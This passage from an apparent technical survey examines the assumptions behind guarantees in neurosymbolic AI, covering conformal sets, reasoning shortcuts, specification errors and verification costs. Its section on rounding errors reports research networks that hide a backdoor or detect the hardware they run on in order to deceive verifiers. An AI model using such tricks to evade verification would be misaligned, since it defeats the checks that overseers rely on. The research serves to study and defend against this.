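*Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) compares several ways of combining conformal prediction with background knowledge. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) introduces COCOCO, a method that makes the conformal sets for symbols and answers agree. It removes every combination of symbols that leads to no listed answer and every answer that no listed combination supports.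 Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues prove that one pass of these removals is enough to make the sets agree.

The deletions reduce the guarantee. The right combination can now disappear because either set missed, so two sets with 90 per cent coverage guarantee only 80 per cent afterwards. These are the results for the symbols in systems built with DeepProbLog:

| Task | Combinations per set, before and after | Measured coverage, before and after |
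|---|---|---|
| Symptoms in chest X-rays | 5.3 → 2.9 | 91% → 83% |
| Attributes of objects in photographs | 6.3 → 5.9 | 92% → 84% |
| Opinions in restaurant reviews | 75.1 → 53.5 | 90% → 83% |
| Digit sums with misleading training data | 100 → 12.1 | 100% → 90% |

The apparent success in the last row, the greatest in the table, comes entirely from the listed totals. The original sets contained all 100 pairs of digits, so the network's reading of the digits excluded none, and the 12 remaining pairs are those that add up to one of the totals.

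The guarantee for the answers also depends on the rules. In the photograph task, the listed attributes can't separate dogs from horses or cars from trucks. This lowers the guaranteed coverage of the answers to 62 per cent, although measured coverage was 89 per cent.

COCOCO took at most 1.5 times as long to run as the original systems. That ratio could rise with many symbols, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. The standard construction also produces larger sets as the number of symbols grows, because the union bound requires it to divide the permitted miss rate among them. Bortolotti and colleagues offer a variant that avoids this division and lets the user fix the size of the sets instead of the miss rate. For the X-rays, with at most two answers and five combinations, the variant guaranteed average coverage of 82 per cent for answers and 77 per cent for combinations.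 Measured coverage was 91 and 89 per cent, respectively.

### A statistical bound inside a verifier

Verifying a car's control loop requires a limit on the perception network's error, but usually nobody can prove one. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, obtain the limit by conformal prediction and use proof for the rest of the verification.

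They test the idea on mountain car, a standard simulation in which an underpowered car has to swing back and forth in a valley to reach the top of a hill. One network estimates the car's position from a greyscale image, and another, with two hidden layers of 16 units, chooses the thrust. The equations of motion are exact. The step from position to image to estimate is too complex to verify, so Waite and colleagues replace it with the true position plus an unknown error:

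1. They simulate 4,000 runs with blurred images and set half of them aside for testing.
2. They divide the track into M regions, because the size of the error depends strongly on where the car is. A search algorithm chooses the boundaries using 500 runs. It favours tight bounds where the car spends most time and early in a run, since early errors have longer to grow.
3. For each region, the score of a run is the largest error that occurs while the car is there. The other 1,500 runs give a conformal bound with a miss rate of 0.05/M.
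4. Verisig, a verifier for control loops with neural networks, computes every state that the car could reach in 90 steps if the error never exceeds the bound for its region.

By the union bound, the errors stay within all M bounds for a whole run with probability at least 95 per cent. When they do, the proof in step 4 applies, so the car stays within the computed states with at least that probability. The score covers a whole run, so there is no need to add up risks over 90 steps.

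The table compares the results with those of an earlier method by Matthew Cleaveland and colleagues, which sets a separate error bound for each time step. A smaller set of reachable states makes it easier to prove that the car avoids unsafe states.

| Error bound | Largest set of reachable states | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole track | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| One for each time step | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
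| One for each of 3 regions | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
| One for each of 7 regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

With seven regions, the largest set is about half as large as the earlier method's and takes five times as long to compute. When the possible positions fall on both sides of a boundary, Verisig has to analyze each region's case separately.

In a follow-up paper, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) tuned the earlier method with more data. That method's largest set shrank to 0.177, which reduces the advantage from 49 to 35 per cent. On 2,000 test runs, the errors stayed within the seven-region bounds 95.2 per cent of the time, close to the target.

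Geng and colleagues also verified a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using laser distance readings. The regions hardly helped. They reduced the total area of reachable states only from 2.469 square metres, the best time-based result, to 2.456, and increased the computation time from 196 hours to 213. The verified distance from the wall improved by about a centimetre, to 21 centimetres. Most of the computation came from the steering, which always turns fully left or fully right and creates two cases whenever the direction is uncertain. Merging similar cases more aggressively cut the time to 74 hours but increased the area by a quarter.

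At 95 per cent confidence, one run in 20 can still leave the computed states, though such a run doesn't necessarily crash. Reaching 99.9 per cent with seven regions would require at least 6,999 calibration runs. The mountain car's controller also received the exact speed, so the bounds cover only errors in position.

### When conditions change

If a car is calibrated in summer and driven in winter, the new images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration data, so the theorems, read strictly, provide no guarantee. With the coverage rates of 97 per cent by day and 27 per cent at night, raising the share of night images from a tenth to half would cut average coverage from 90 to 62 per cent, even if day and night images each looked the same as before.

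A change in the data matters for the guarantee when it occurs between calibration and use. Waite and colleagues trained their perception network on images with altered contrast and calibrated it on blurred ones. The guarantee holds for blurred images although the network never trained on them, but it doesn't extend to a different kind of blur. Waite and colleagues leave the transfer of a guarantee from simulation to a real vehicle for future work.

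If designers can limit the size of the change, part of the guarantee still holds. For example, if no event's probability changes by more than 5 percentage points, coverage of 90 per cent falls to no less than 85 per cent. The same change could raise a failure rate of 0.1 per cent to 5.1 per cent, in which case the 2,995 tests behind the original claim would provide almost no assurance. The objection is therefore much more serious for claims about rare failures than for prediction sets with moderate coverage.

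Angelopoulos and Bates cover extensions for changing conditions. One gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new conditions. If night driving rises to half of all driving, each night image would count nine times as much as a daytime image, which restores the 90 per cent average. But the 500 images then provide only about as much information as 180 equally weighted ones. The designer has to know or estimate the new mix, and weighting can't help with snow if the calibration set has no images of it.

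Another approach adjusts the threshold during use, enlarging the prediction sets after a miss and shrinking them after a success. This can keep the long-run miss rate near its target even when the data are not exchangeable. But it needs the correct label soon after each prediction, and the car may make many misses before the threshold has adjusted enough.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* cites the bounds of Waite and colleagues as an example of what a perception component's interface specification could contain. It recommends that the component's assumptions include limits on distribution shift, and that the component report "unknown" when they no longer hold. The component then needs a separate way to detect distribution shift, which will have its own error rate.

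## Assumptions that a guarantee depends on

Distribution shift undermines a guarantee by changing the inputs, but a guarantee can also fail to protect people when the inputs are as expected. The symbols may not mean what their names suggest, the rule may not be what people wanted, the running program may differ from the mathematics, or the guarantees for the parts may not imply a guarantee for the whole system.

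### When "red light" means something else

Any method that reasons over a network's symbols depends on those symbols matching the world. This includes compiled circuits, verification of a network together with its reasoner, constrained output layers, and shields that use camera input. Developers often train such systems on final answers alone, because labelling every symbol in every image is a lot of work. For a self-driving car, the training data would then record that the car should have stopped, but not whether the reason was a red light or a pedestrian.

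*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses reasoning shortcuts, in which a system gets the best possible score on its training data with symbols that don't match reality. Suppose the rule is to stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A network can learn to predict "red light" for both and still give the right answer on every image, even if the training data contain every combination of lights and pedestrians.

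Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) note in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that shortcuts don't matter to someone who only needs accurate answers that obey the rule, but they become a problem when someone relies on the symbols themselves. If a network reports pedestrians as red lights, and engineers reuse it in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. Engineers could correctly prove that the ambulance always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is true, but the proof wouldn't protect these pedestrians.

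The 2023 paper also gives a formula for the number of ways to fit the training data. Let α be a way of translating true situations into symbols, and β the rule that turns symbols into an answer. The number is

Σ_α 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every situation g in the training data}

One of these translations is the intended one, and the others are shortcuts. With two symbols, "red light" and "pedestrian", there are four possible situations. The network has to report a clear road as clear. It can report each of the other three situations as any of the three that require stopping, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 translations, 26 of them shortcuts. If one network saw only the traffic light and another saw only the pavement and crossing, only the intended translation would remain. But this requires something that reliably finds those parts of the image first.

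Treating symbols as independent makes shortcuts harder to notice. Suppose a network can tell that there is a reason to stop, but not which one. It would represent this uncertainty accurately by giving "red light only" and "pedestrian only" a probability of 0.5 each, so the probability of having to stop would be 1. A system with independent symbols, each at 0.5, computes only 0.75. Setting either symbol's probability to 1 raises the result to 1, so training favours false confidence. Emile van Krieken and colleagues analysed this problem in a 2025 paper.

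### Digits that are all zero

In an extreme case described by Marra and colleagues, a system reads three images of digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by calling every image 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. The rule then holds with probability 1 and the semantic loss is zero. A verifier would also certify the system as robust to any change in the images, because its output never changes.

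In the standard digit-sum task, the training data give the actual total, which rules this solution out. If the data contain every pair of digits and the network reads each image separately, no shortcuts remain, because two images of the same digit d must add up to 2d. With less data, shortcuts can return. If the only examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network can read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading, even though no individual digit is labelled.

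Another remedy is to train on several tasks at once. In their 2025 overview, Marconato and colleagues suggest predicting both the sum and the product of the two original pairs, and state that only the correct reading then fits. This is wrong, because a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 gets the same sums and products. The error shows that even experts can easily miss shortcuts when they check by hand.

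In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) present a program that checks whether the constraints determine what the symbols mean. It takes the intended meaning of each network output and searches for another assignment of meanings that satisfies all the constraints. If there is none, the constraints determine the meanings. Finding one alternative is enough to show that they don't, but ruling out all alternatives can require an exhaustive search. The researchers prove that the problem is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution.

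### How common shortcuts are

Takemura and colleagues ran their check on eight tasks from rsbench, a collection of test problems for studying shortcuts, and found that all eight allowed them. Requiring each output to have a different meaning removed the shortcuts in two tasks, both about handwritten digits. For the two driving tasks, the search reached its limit of 10,000 alternatives in about half a second. The counts for the driving and shape tasks come from only two to eight artificial examples each, and more examples could only lower them. These counts show that the rules alone don't determine what the symbols mean, but not how many shortcuts would remain with a full training set.

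Trained systems provide more direct evidence. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) introduced rsbench in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* and tested several systems on it. The table shows their results for DeepProbLog, trained only on final answers. The F1 score combines the share of true cases a system finds with the share of its reports that are right. A perfect score is 1.

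| Task | F1, final answers | F1, symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Sums from a restricted set of digit pairs | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Synthetic driving scenes | 0.80 | 0.49 |

They also tried the ambulance rule on the driving scenes without retraining. DeepProbLog's score for final answers fell from 0.80 to 0.62, and Logic Tensor Networks' score fell from 0.82 to 0.72.

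The benchmark uses tasks chosen to provoke shortcuts, so we can't use its results to estimate how often shortcuts occur in practice, and nobody has a good estimate. The results do show that a high score on final answers is almost no evidence about the symbols.

### Which remedies work, and how many labels they need

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols in some of the training images. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) presents a way to do this with very few labels. Its networks turn each image into a point in an abstract space, and labelled examples mark where each symbol belongs. A new image gets the symbol whose examples are nearest. Training then has to both satisfy the rule and respect these distances.

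The table compares this prototype method with earlier remedies on the restricted digit sums. Reconstruction requires a second network to redraw the image from the symbols, which discourages merging different digits into one symbol. Entropy regularisation encourages the network to use all the symbols about equally often. The last three columns give the F1 score for the digits in three kinds of neurosymbolic system.

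| Remedy | Digit labels needed | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | None | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | None | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for two digits | Every 4 and every 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Entropy and labels for two digits | Every 4 and every 9 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Prototypes | One image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

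Ten labelled images were therefore enough to fix the problem in all three systems, but every symbol needs an example. On the task with coloured shapes, DeepProbLog with prototypes scored 0.94 when every shape and colour had an example, 0.65 when one of them lacked an example, and 0.42 when two did.

Real driving images are much harder. BDD-OIA is a set of dashcam images with 21 yes-or-no symbols, such as "red light" and "obstacle". Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 images, which took 2,646 labels, and DeepProbLog's F1 score for the symbols rose from 0.08 to 0.16. This gain could easily be due to chance, because the scores varied between runs by 0.13 to 0.15, though they present it as an improvement. A measure of how far the network merges different symbols fell more clearly, from 0.82 to 0.35. According to the 2025 overview, researchers have tested four kinds of remedy on BDD-OIA, including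 direct labelling, and none prevented all shortcuts.

In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut by labelling requires an example of every combination of symbols, and 21 yes-or-no symbols have about two million combinations. Takemura and colleagues tried a different repair, adding constraints that each fix the meaning of one output. BDD-OIA needed 21 constraints, one for every output, so its traffic rules did not reduce the number needed. On the synthetic version, which also has 21 outputs, the repair failed within 100 attempts. This is puzzling because fixing all 21 outputs should leave only the intended meaning.

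Engineers can sometimes add a rule instead of labels. If the rule is that "red light" and "green light" can't both be true, a network that reports pedestrians as red lights will break it on images of pedestrians at a green light. This works only if the training data contain such images, and some tasks, such as arithmetic, have no rule to add.

Detecting a shortcut takes far fewer labels than preventing one. To check whether a system's "red light" symbol also responds to pedestrians, testers can collect images with a pedestrian and no red light and count how often the symbol switches on. If it stays off in all of 299 independently drawn images, its error rate on such images is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Without any labels, developers can train several copies of a system and compare their symbols. If the copies reach the same answers with different symbols, at least some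 have learned a shortcut. Matching symbols do not rule out a shortcut, because all the copies may have learned the same one.

### Rules that miss their purpose

Verifiers, masks, shields and solvers all apply a rule without checking that it is correct. The rule may be wrong because a language model mistranslated it, but rules that experts write directly in a formal language can also be wrong.

In a well-known example from aviation, an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 after landing in heavy rain and shifting wind, and two people died. The aircraft's software allowed reverse thrust only when sensors detected enough weight on both main landing gears. It released the spoilers, wing panels that help slow the aircraft, under the same condition or when the wheels were turning fast enough. These rules were meant to prevent either from operating in flight. The aircraft touched down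 on one side first and its wheels slid on the water, so the software withheld both for about nine seconds. Investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions but also cited these design features. The software had followed its rules, so a proof that it met its specification would have been correct.

The driving rule has a similar weakness, because a car that always brakes satisfies it. A designer could exclude this car by also requiring acceleration when there is no red light and no car in front. That leaves four permitted combinations instead of five, one for each road situation. But the stricter rule forbids braking for a pedestrian when the road is otherwise clear, because "pedestrian" isn't one of the four symbols. The designer would need more symbols to exclude the car that always brakes and still allow braking whenever it is necessary.

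Engineers can test a specification on systems they know to be good or bad. The rule is too weak if a car that always brakes passes, and it is too strict or lacks a symbol if a recording of a careful driver fails. Manginas and colleagues couldn't have found the missing pedestrian symbol this way, because they had discarded the frames in which the car had stopped for a pedestrian. For small rules, a solver can also list every permitted combination for a person to review, and "brake on a clear road" would be easy to spot in a list of five. None of these tests can prove that a specification is complete, because the full requirement isn't written down anywhere.

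### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Proofs about networks depend on the assumptions that the verifier calculates correctly and that the deployed program computes the function in the proof. Rounding can break both assumptions. Most verifiers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, and optimisers such as Gurobi treat a constraint as satisfied if it is violated by less than a set tolerance, by default one millionth. A verifier that is sound and complete in theory can therefore still give wrong results.

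In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found inputs to an ordinary trained network that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness results. Dániel Zombori and colleagues (2021) built networks whose actual robustness differed radically from what a leading complete verifier computed. They also showed that an attacker could use this to hide a backdoor, a secret trigger that changes the network's answers. A very small change to the weights defeated their attack, but they expected others to be possible.

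A verifier can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up so that its limits always contain the exact result, but Szász and colleagues show that these limits can still exclude the deployed program's result. The program rounds too, and its result can depend on the order of operations. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 from left to right but 1 if the subtraction comes first, and a graphics processor may change the order from one run to the next. They built networks that detect such features of the machine they run on and change their behavior accordingly, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. They also argue that properly verifying the deployed program requires much more computation.

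The researchers designed these networks to deceive, so the 100 per cent failure rate doesn't mean that most published proofs are wrong. The result matters most to anyone who certifies a network from a supplier they don't trust. For ordinary networks, a wide margin between output scores offers some protection against rounding error. When a program adds n numbers in single precision, in any order, the rounding error is at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values sum to 100, the error is at most 0.006. A proof that "brake" scores 0.5 higher than "accelerate" would still hold with an error of this size in the final scores, but a proof that it scores 0.001 higher might not. A full analysis also has to follow the errors from layer to layer.

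Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming mistakes. Normal benchmarks are bad at revealing these, because a false proof comes to light only if somebody finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench, a benchmark for testing verifiers, uses networks with planted counterexamples that the usual search methods tend to miss, so any proof a verifier reports for one of these problems is wrong. Its designers used it to find bugs in leading verifiers, but a verifier that passes may still have bugs that the benchmark doesn't trigger.

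### Proofs that a second program can check

Instead of trusting a verifier, users can require it to produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. The small network from the chapter on verification, whose output is y = 1.5 − |x| for x between −1 and 1, shows how this works. The verifier claims that y is always above zero. The proof splits the problem into two cases and, for each, lists inequalities that can't all be true:

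1. If x ≥ 0, a counterexample would need 1.5 − x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 1. Adding these gives 1.5 ≤ 1, which is false.
2. If x ≤ 0, it would need 1.5 + x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 1. Adding these also gives 1.5 ≤ 1.

If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, Farkas' lemma guarantees that multiplying each inequality by some suitable number and adding the results will give a contradiction. The verifier has to find these numbers. The checker only has to multiply and add, which it can do with exact fractions, and confirm that the cases cover everything.

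In 2022, Omri Isac and colleagues added proof production to the verifier Marabou. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, proof production almost always succeeded and added very little running time. Proof size is a bigger concern for larger networks, because each of the verifier's many cases needs its own contradiction. Remi Desmartin and colleagues later wrote a checker for these proofs in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover, so that they could prove the checker itself correct.

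A checked proof removes the need to trust the verifier's arithmetic and code. But the proof still assumes that the network computes with exact numbers, while the deployed program rounds, so the gap that Szász and colleagues exploited remains. To close it, engineers would have to model the rounding or prove a margin wide enough to cover the resulting error.

### Guarantees that don't connect

Engineers often certify a system one part at a time. Shields with a separate perception network depend on this approach, as does the Simplex design, which has a monitor and a backup controller. Assume-guarantee reasoning gives the condition for combining the parts' guarantees. Suppose the camera software guarantees G₁ whenever assumption A₁ holds, and the braking system guarantees G₂ whenever A₂ holds. Together they guarantee G₂ under A₁ only if G₁ implies A₂.

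A detector might guarantee that, in daylight, it reports every red light by the time the car is 45 metres from the stop line. The braking system might guarantee that a car travelling at 20 metres per second stops before the line if the report arrives at least 50 metres away. The system takes half a second to react, during which the car travels 10 metres, and the car then needs another 40 metres to stop at a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. If the report arrives at 45 metres, both guarantees hold, but the car stops 5 metres past the line. At 18 metres per second the car needs only 41.4 metres, so with a lower speed limit a report at 45 metres would be early enough.

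The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because its navigation software relied on an assumption that held for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5. The software had worked on Ariane 4, where engineers had established that a value related to horizontal speed would always fit into a 16-bit number, but nobody had checked that this was also true for Ariane 5. The new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, so the value became too large and the navigation units shut down. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

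A mismatch between one component's statistical guarantee and another's assumption can be harder to notice. If only 2 per cent of frames show a red light, a detector that never reports one is still right about the light in 98 per cent of frames. A guarantee of 98 per cent accuracy over all frames therefore doesn't justify a controller's assumption that the detector finds 98 per cent of red lights. When the guarantee does match the assumption, the bounds on the components' failure rates can be added (the union bound). If the detector misses at most 1 per cent of red lights and the brakes fail on at most 0.1 per cent of approaches to a red light, the car fails to stop on at most 1.1 per cent of those approaches.

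The best protection is to write each assumption and guarantee in the same formal language and have a solver check every implication. In Waite and colleagues' method, the verifier assumed exactly the error bound that they had obtained for the perception network. Manginas and colleagues verified the networks and the rule together, so they did not have to connect separate guarantees for the two, but their proof did not cover the brakes. Monitors can check some assumptions on the road, and tests of the whole vehicle can reveal connections that nobody wrote down, including those missing from a shield's model of the environment.

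Reasoning about control loops can become circular. For example, a car's detector may work only at low speeds, and the controller may keep the car slow enough only if the detector has worked. Engineers can avoid this circularity by showing that the car starts at a safe speed and that, if the detector and the controller have both met their guarantees up to one moment, they will also meet them at the next. If the car can start too fast for the detector, the argument fails, even if the proof for every later step is correct.

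## Comparing guarantees and costs across methods

Even when the assumptions behind two guarantees hold, one may take far more computation to prove than the other, and published running times are often a poor basis for choosing between them. In a fair comparison, both methods try to prove the same property on the same inputs, with the same time limit and hardware, and the results include the cases that either method failed to settle.

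### Threads and timeouts

The digit-sum experiment by Manginas and colleagues meets most of these conditions. Both methods had to certify the same sums on the same machine within the same 72-hour limit. But the researchers compared elapsed time, and the end-to-end method ran on a single processor thread while the optimiser in the hybrid method could use up to 1,024. For the same elapsed time, the hybrid method could therefore have done up to about a thousand times as much computation. The optimiser sets the number of threads automatically and the paper doesn't report it, so readers can't calculate the difference in computation from the published times.

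The conclusion that the end-to-end method scales better still holds, because the comparison favoured the slower method. It also holds against Marabou, which was slower even though it checked only the digit network. An unequal comparison that favours the slower method can show which method needs less computation, but not how much less.

The timeouts are harder to see on the graph. With six digits and changes of up to 0.001, the hybrid method finished fewer than 5 per cent of the 1,666 examples, and the graph shows the average for only those. Dividing 72 hours by at most 83 finished examples gives at least 52 minutes for each. With changes of up to 0.01, the method's line on the graph stops at four digits.

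Averaging runtime over only the solved problems can reverse a ranking of verifiers. Suppose one verifier solves 90 of 100 problems in 1 second each and times out after 100 seconds on each of the other ten, while a second solves all 100 in 5 seconds each. The first looks five times faster on the problems it solved, but it ran for 1,090 seconds in total, against 500 for the second, and left ten problems unsolved. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the number of problems solved within each of several time limits, or by counting each timeout as at least the full limit.

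### When a one-time cost pays off

Suppose that compiling a rule takes 3,600 seconds and each query to the circuit then takes 0.01 seconds, while a method that doesn't compile takes 1 second per query. In general, a method with a one-time cost F and a cost b per query beats a method that costs a per query when the number of queries n satisfies

F + b·n < a·n, or n > F / (a − b)

Here, F / (a − b) is 3,600 / 0.99, or about 3,636.4, so compilation saves time overall once there are at least 3,637 queries. Training on 60,000 examples for ten passes makes 600,000 queries, which take 2 hours and 40 minutes with the circuit and almost seven days without it. But if the developers revise the rule after every 1,000 queries, they have to recompile it each time, and the circuit never saves as much time as the hour spent compiling it.

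The break-even point can rise quickly as the rule grows. If each additional symbol doubles the compilation time, ten more symbols raise it to about six weeks. Compilation would then save time overall only after 3.7 million queries, even if the time per query stayed the same.

The time limit for each query can matter more than the total computing time. A car that has to react within a tenth of a second can't use a method that takes 1 second per query, however few queries it makes. The calculation also assumes that both methods give the same guarantee. If one returns an exact probability and the other an estimate without bounds, the number of queries isn't enough to choose between them.

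### Memory, energy and people's time

A method can need too much memory for a device even when it runs fast enough. A circuit with a billion operations takes up 16 gigabytes if each operation is stored in 16 bytes, which fits on a server but not on a microcontroller. TinyNS, a 2024 system, searches for combinations of neural and symbolic parts that fit a small device's limits on memory and response time.

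Energy is power multiplied by time, so the fastest method doesn't always use the least energy. A graphics processor that draws 500 watts for 1 second uses 500 joules, while a processor core that draws 10 watts for 20 seconds uses 200 joules.

Tables of results rarely include the time people spend writing rules, checking them and labeling examples. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2026) lists the learning curve and the lack of user-friendly tools among the difficulties that developers face. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each of the 1,467 rules that AWS's policy-checking service extracted from one document, the review would take 49 hours, about as long as 17,600 checks of 10 seconds each. Like compilation, the review is done once but must be repeated whenever the policy changes.

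### How run time divides between networks and rules

Workload studies measure which parts of a system take the most time. Zachary Susskind and colleagues published an early one in 2021. In 2024, Zishen Wan and colleagues profiled neurosymbolic systems on CPUs, GPUs and small embedded chips. According to Mättas and colleagues, Wan's group recorded running time, memory use and the mix of operations. They also report that the group later used such profiles to argue for designing hardware and software together.

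More recent measurements of constrained decoding also show how run time divides. If constraints multiply the running time by r, they account for a share of 1 − 1/r:

| System | Slowdown | Share of run time due to constraints |
|---|---|---|
| JSON schemas on two models of about 8 billion parameters (Verma) | 1.05 to 1.27 times | 5 to 21% |
| Filling gaps in code, 33 billion parameters | 1.2 times | 17% |
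| Filling gaps in code, 1.3 billion parameters | 4.2 times | 76% |

The share of time spent on constraints limits what faster hardware can achieve. When constraints take 76 per cent of the time, a chip that runs the network ten times faster makes the whole system only about 1.3 times faster. Checking constraints ten times faster would make the system about 3.2 times faster.

These shares of running time go out of date when the software improves. If reasoning over a circuit takes 90 per cent of the time and a method such as KLay makes it 100 times faster, its share falls to 8 per cent. Figures from 2021 or 2024 therefore describe the programs and hardware of that time. Mättas and colleagues propose a more durable test, which measures accuracy at a fixed computing budget and records how accuracy changes with the ratio of symbolic to neural operations.

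### Which limitations the literature records

Mättas and colleagues also recorded the limitations visible in 152 published papers, making 313 entries. Each entry classifies a paper by goal (such as performance or reliability), by how the network is coupled to the symbols, and by role in the system. It can also label limitations, including "cost overhead", "guarantee scope" and "artifact validity risk", the risk that a formula or program is well formed but wrong.

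One kind of coupling is certified checking, in which a checker verifies a property under explicit assumptions. These are the labels for it:

| Goal and role | Papers listed | Guarantee scope | Cost | Artifact validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, reasoning | 13 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Reliability, planning and control | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Performance, reasoning | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Understandability, oversight | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

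Under reliability, limited scope is the most common problem, with 13 labels compared with 8 for cost. The 21 listings cover 17 papers, because all four papers in the last two rows also appear in the first row.

The survey concludes that overhead is highest for formal and certified methods. The labels can't establish this, because they record only that overhead was visible. A checker that adds a millisecond would get the same label as one that adds a day, and a paper might get no label if its method's running time was never measured.

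The coding also has weaknesses that the researchers acknowledge. They did not have two people screen the papers independently or register a protocol in advance, and they left the full codebook to a supplement, so a reader can't tell how often a second person would have assigned the same labels. At least one citation is misplaced, since the survey gives a method for summarising conversations as an example of visual reasoning. In May 2026, the journal *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* listed the survey by Mättas and colleagues as a resubmission awaiting reviewer assignment, so these counts came from a manuscript still under review.

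### Measured benefits beyond accuracy

Proofs about networks mostly concern robustness and safety rules. Users may also care whether a system's confidence is justified and whether it works equally well for different groups of people. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) measured both in programs written in Scallop, the language that keeps only the k most probable derivations of an answer. They compared each program with a purely neural system built on the same type of network, so that differences in the image or audio network wouldn't distort the results.

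The tasks included adding two, three or five handwritten digits, counting how many of the digits were 3 or 4, and recognising speech. In another task, the network had to classify photographs from CIFAR-10 by way of 11 concepts such as "has wheels". The smallest dataset had 40 images for each of 11 kinds of leaf. The main measures were as follows:

| Quality | Measure |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, and the largest gap |
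| Robustness to corruption, such as blur or fog | (accuracy − accuracy on corrupted inputs) / accuracy |
| Robustness to attack | (accuracy − accuracy under attack) / accuracy |
| Parity between groups | Difference in accuracy between majority and minority groups |

The best score on all of these measures is 0. In one set of tests, the attackers had full access to the system, including its symbolic part, and could change each pixel value by up to 0.03. Attacks of this strength succeeded every time on the leaf images, so the researchers lowered the limit to 0.007 to find any difference between the systems.

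Richards and colleagues found that the Scallop programs had an advantage only on some tasks. The programs did better when the task had a known operation, such as addition, and when the input had many dimensions. They needed less data than the neural systems only if the task also had a large imbalance between classes. Sums of five digits have this imbalance, because 6,000 of the 100,000 possible combinations add up to 22 and only one adds up to 45.

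In many of the tasks, the number of derivations, k, had little or no effect on the measures, so a developer may be able to save computation by using a small k. When a Scallop program had learned a reasoning shortcut, it was easier to attack than the neural system, even if both were equally accurate. Wrong symbols can therefore do harm even when nobody reuses them for another task.

These measures have to be read alongside the underlying accuracy. A system that falls from 90 to 72 per cent under corruption loses a fifth of its accuracy, while one that falls from 50 to 45 per cent loses a tenth and scores better, even though it is right much less often. Similarly, a system that performs equally badly for both groups has perfect parity. Richards and colleagues rank any system with an intermediate symbolic step as more interpretable, so their interpretability ranking is not an experimental result.

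Attack tests give an upper bound on the share of images for which a system is robust, and certification gives a lower bound. If an attack changes the answer for 30 per cent of images and a verifier certifies 50 per cent, the true share is between 50 and 70 per cent. Comparing one system's attack result with another's certified result would therefore favour the system that researchers only attacked.

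### Can certainty and scope both be high?

Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, proposes that no AI system can combine perfect certainty with wide scope. He defines certainty by the worst case:

C(M) = 1 − sup_x Pr[f(x) ≠ Spec(x)]

Here f(x) is the output of system M for input x, Spec(x) is the correct output, and sup_x picks out the highest error probability over all inputs. Scope is

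S(M) = K(I) + K(O)

where I is the set of possible inputs and O the set of possible outputs. K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the set. The conjecture is that every "sufficiently expressive" system satisfies

C(M) · S(M) ≤ k

for a single constant k. A system with a scope greater than k would then have some errors that no amount of training could remove.

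Floridi cites several known results in support of the trade-off: more expressive logics usually make reasoning slower, no learning algorithm is best at every possible task, and no program can verify every other program. He doesn't claim to have proved the trade-off, and suspects it will turn out to be an empirical regularity.

The revised formulas still have serious problems. They define scope by Kolmogorov complexity, which doesn't measure how many different inputs a system can handle. A very short program can describe the set of all images of 240 × 320 pixels, while a description of 1,000 particular photographs has to contain the photographs. By this definition, a system that accepts only those 1,000 photographs has wider scope than one that accepts every image of that size.

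Certainty (C) has a similar problem. Floridi assumes that a system computes a fixed function, so if the correct answers are also fixed, the error probability for each input is either 0 or 1. One wrong answer among a billion therefore reduces C to 0, the same score a useless system would get.

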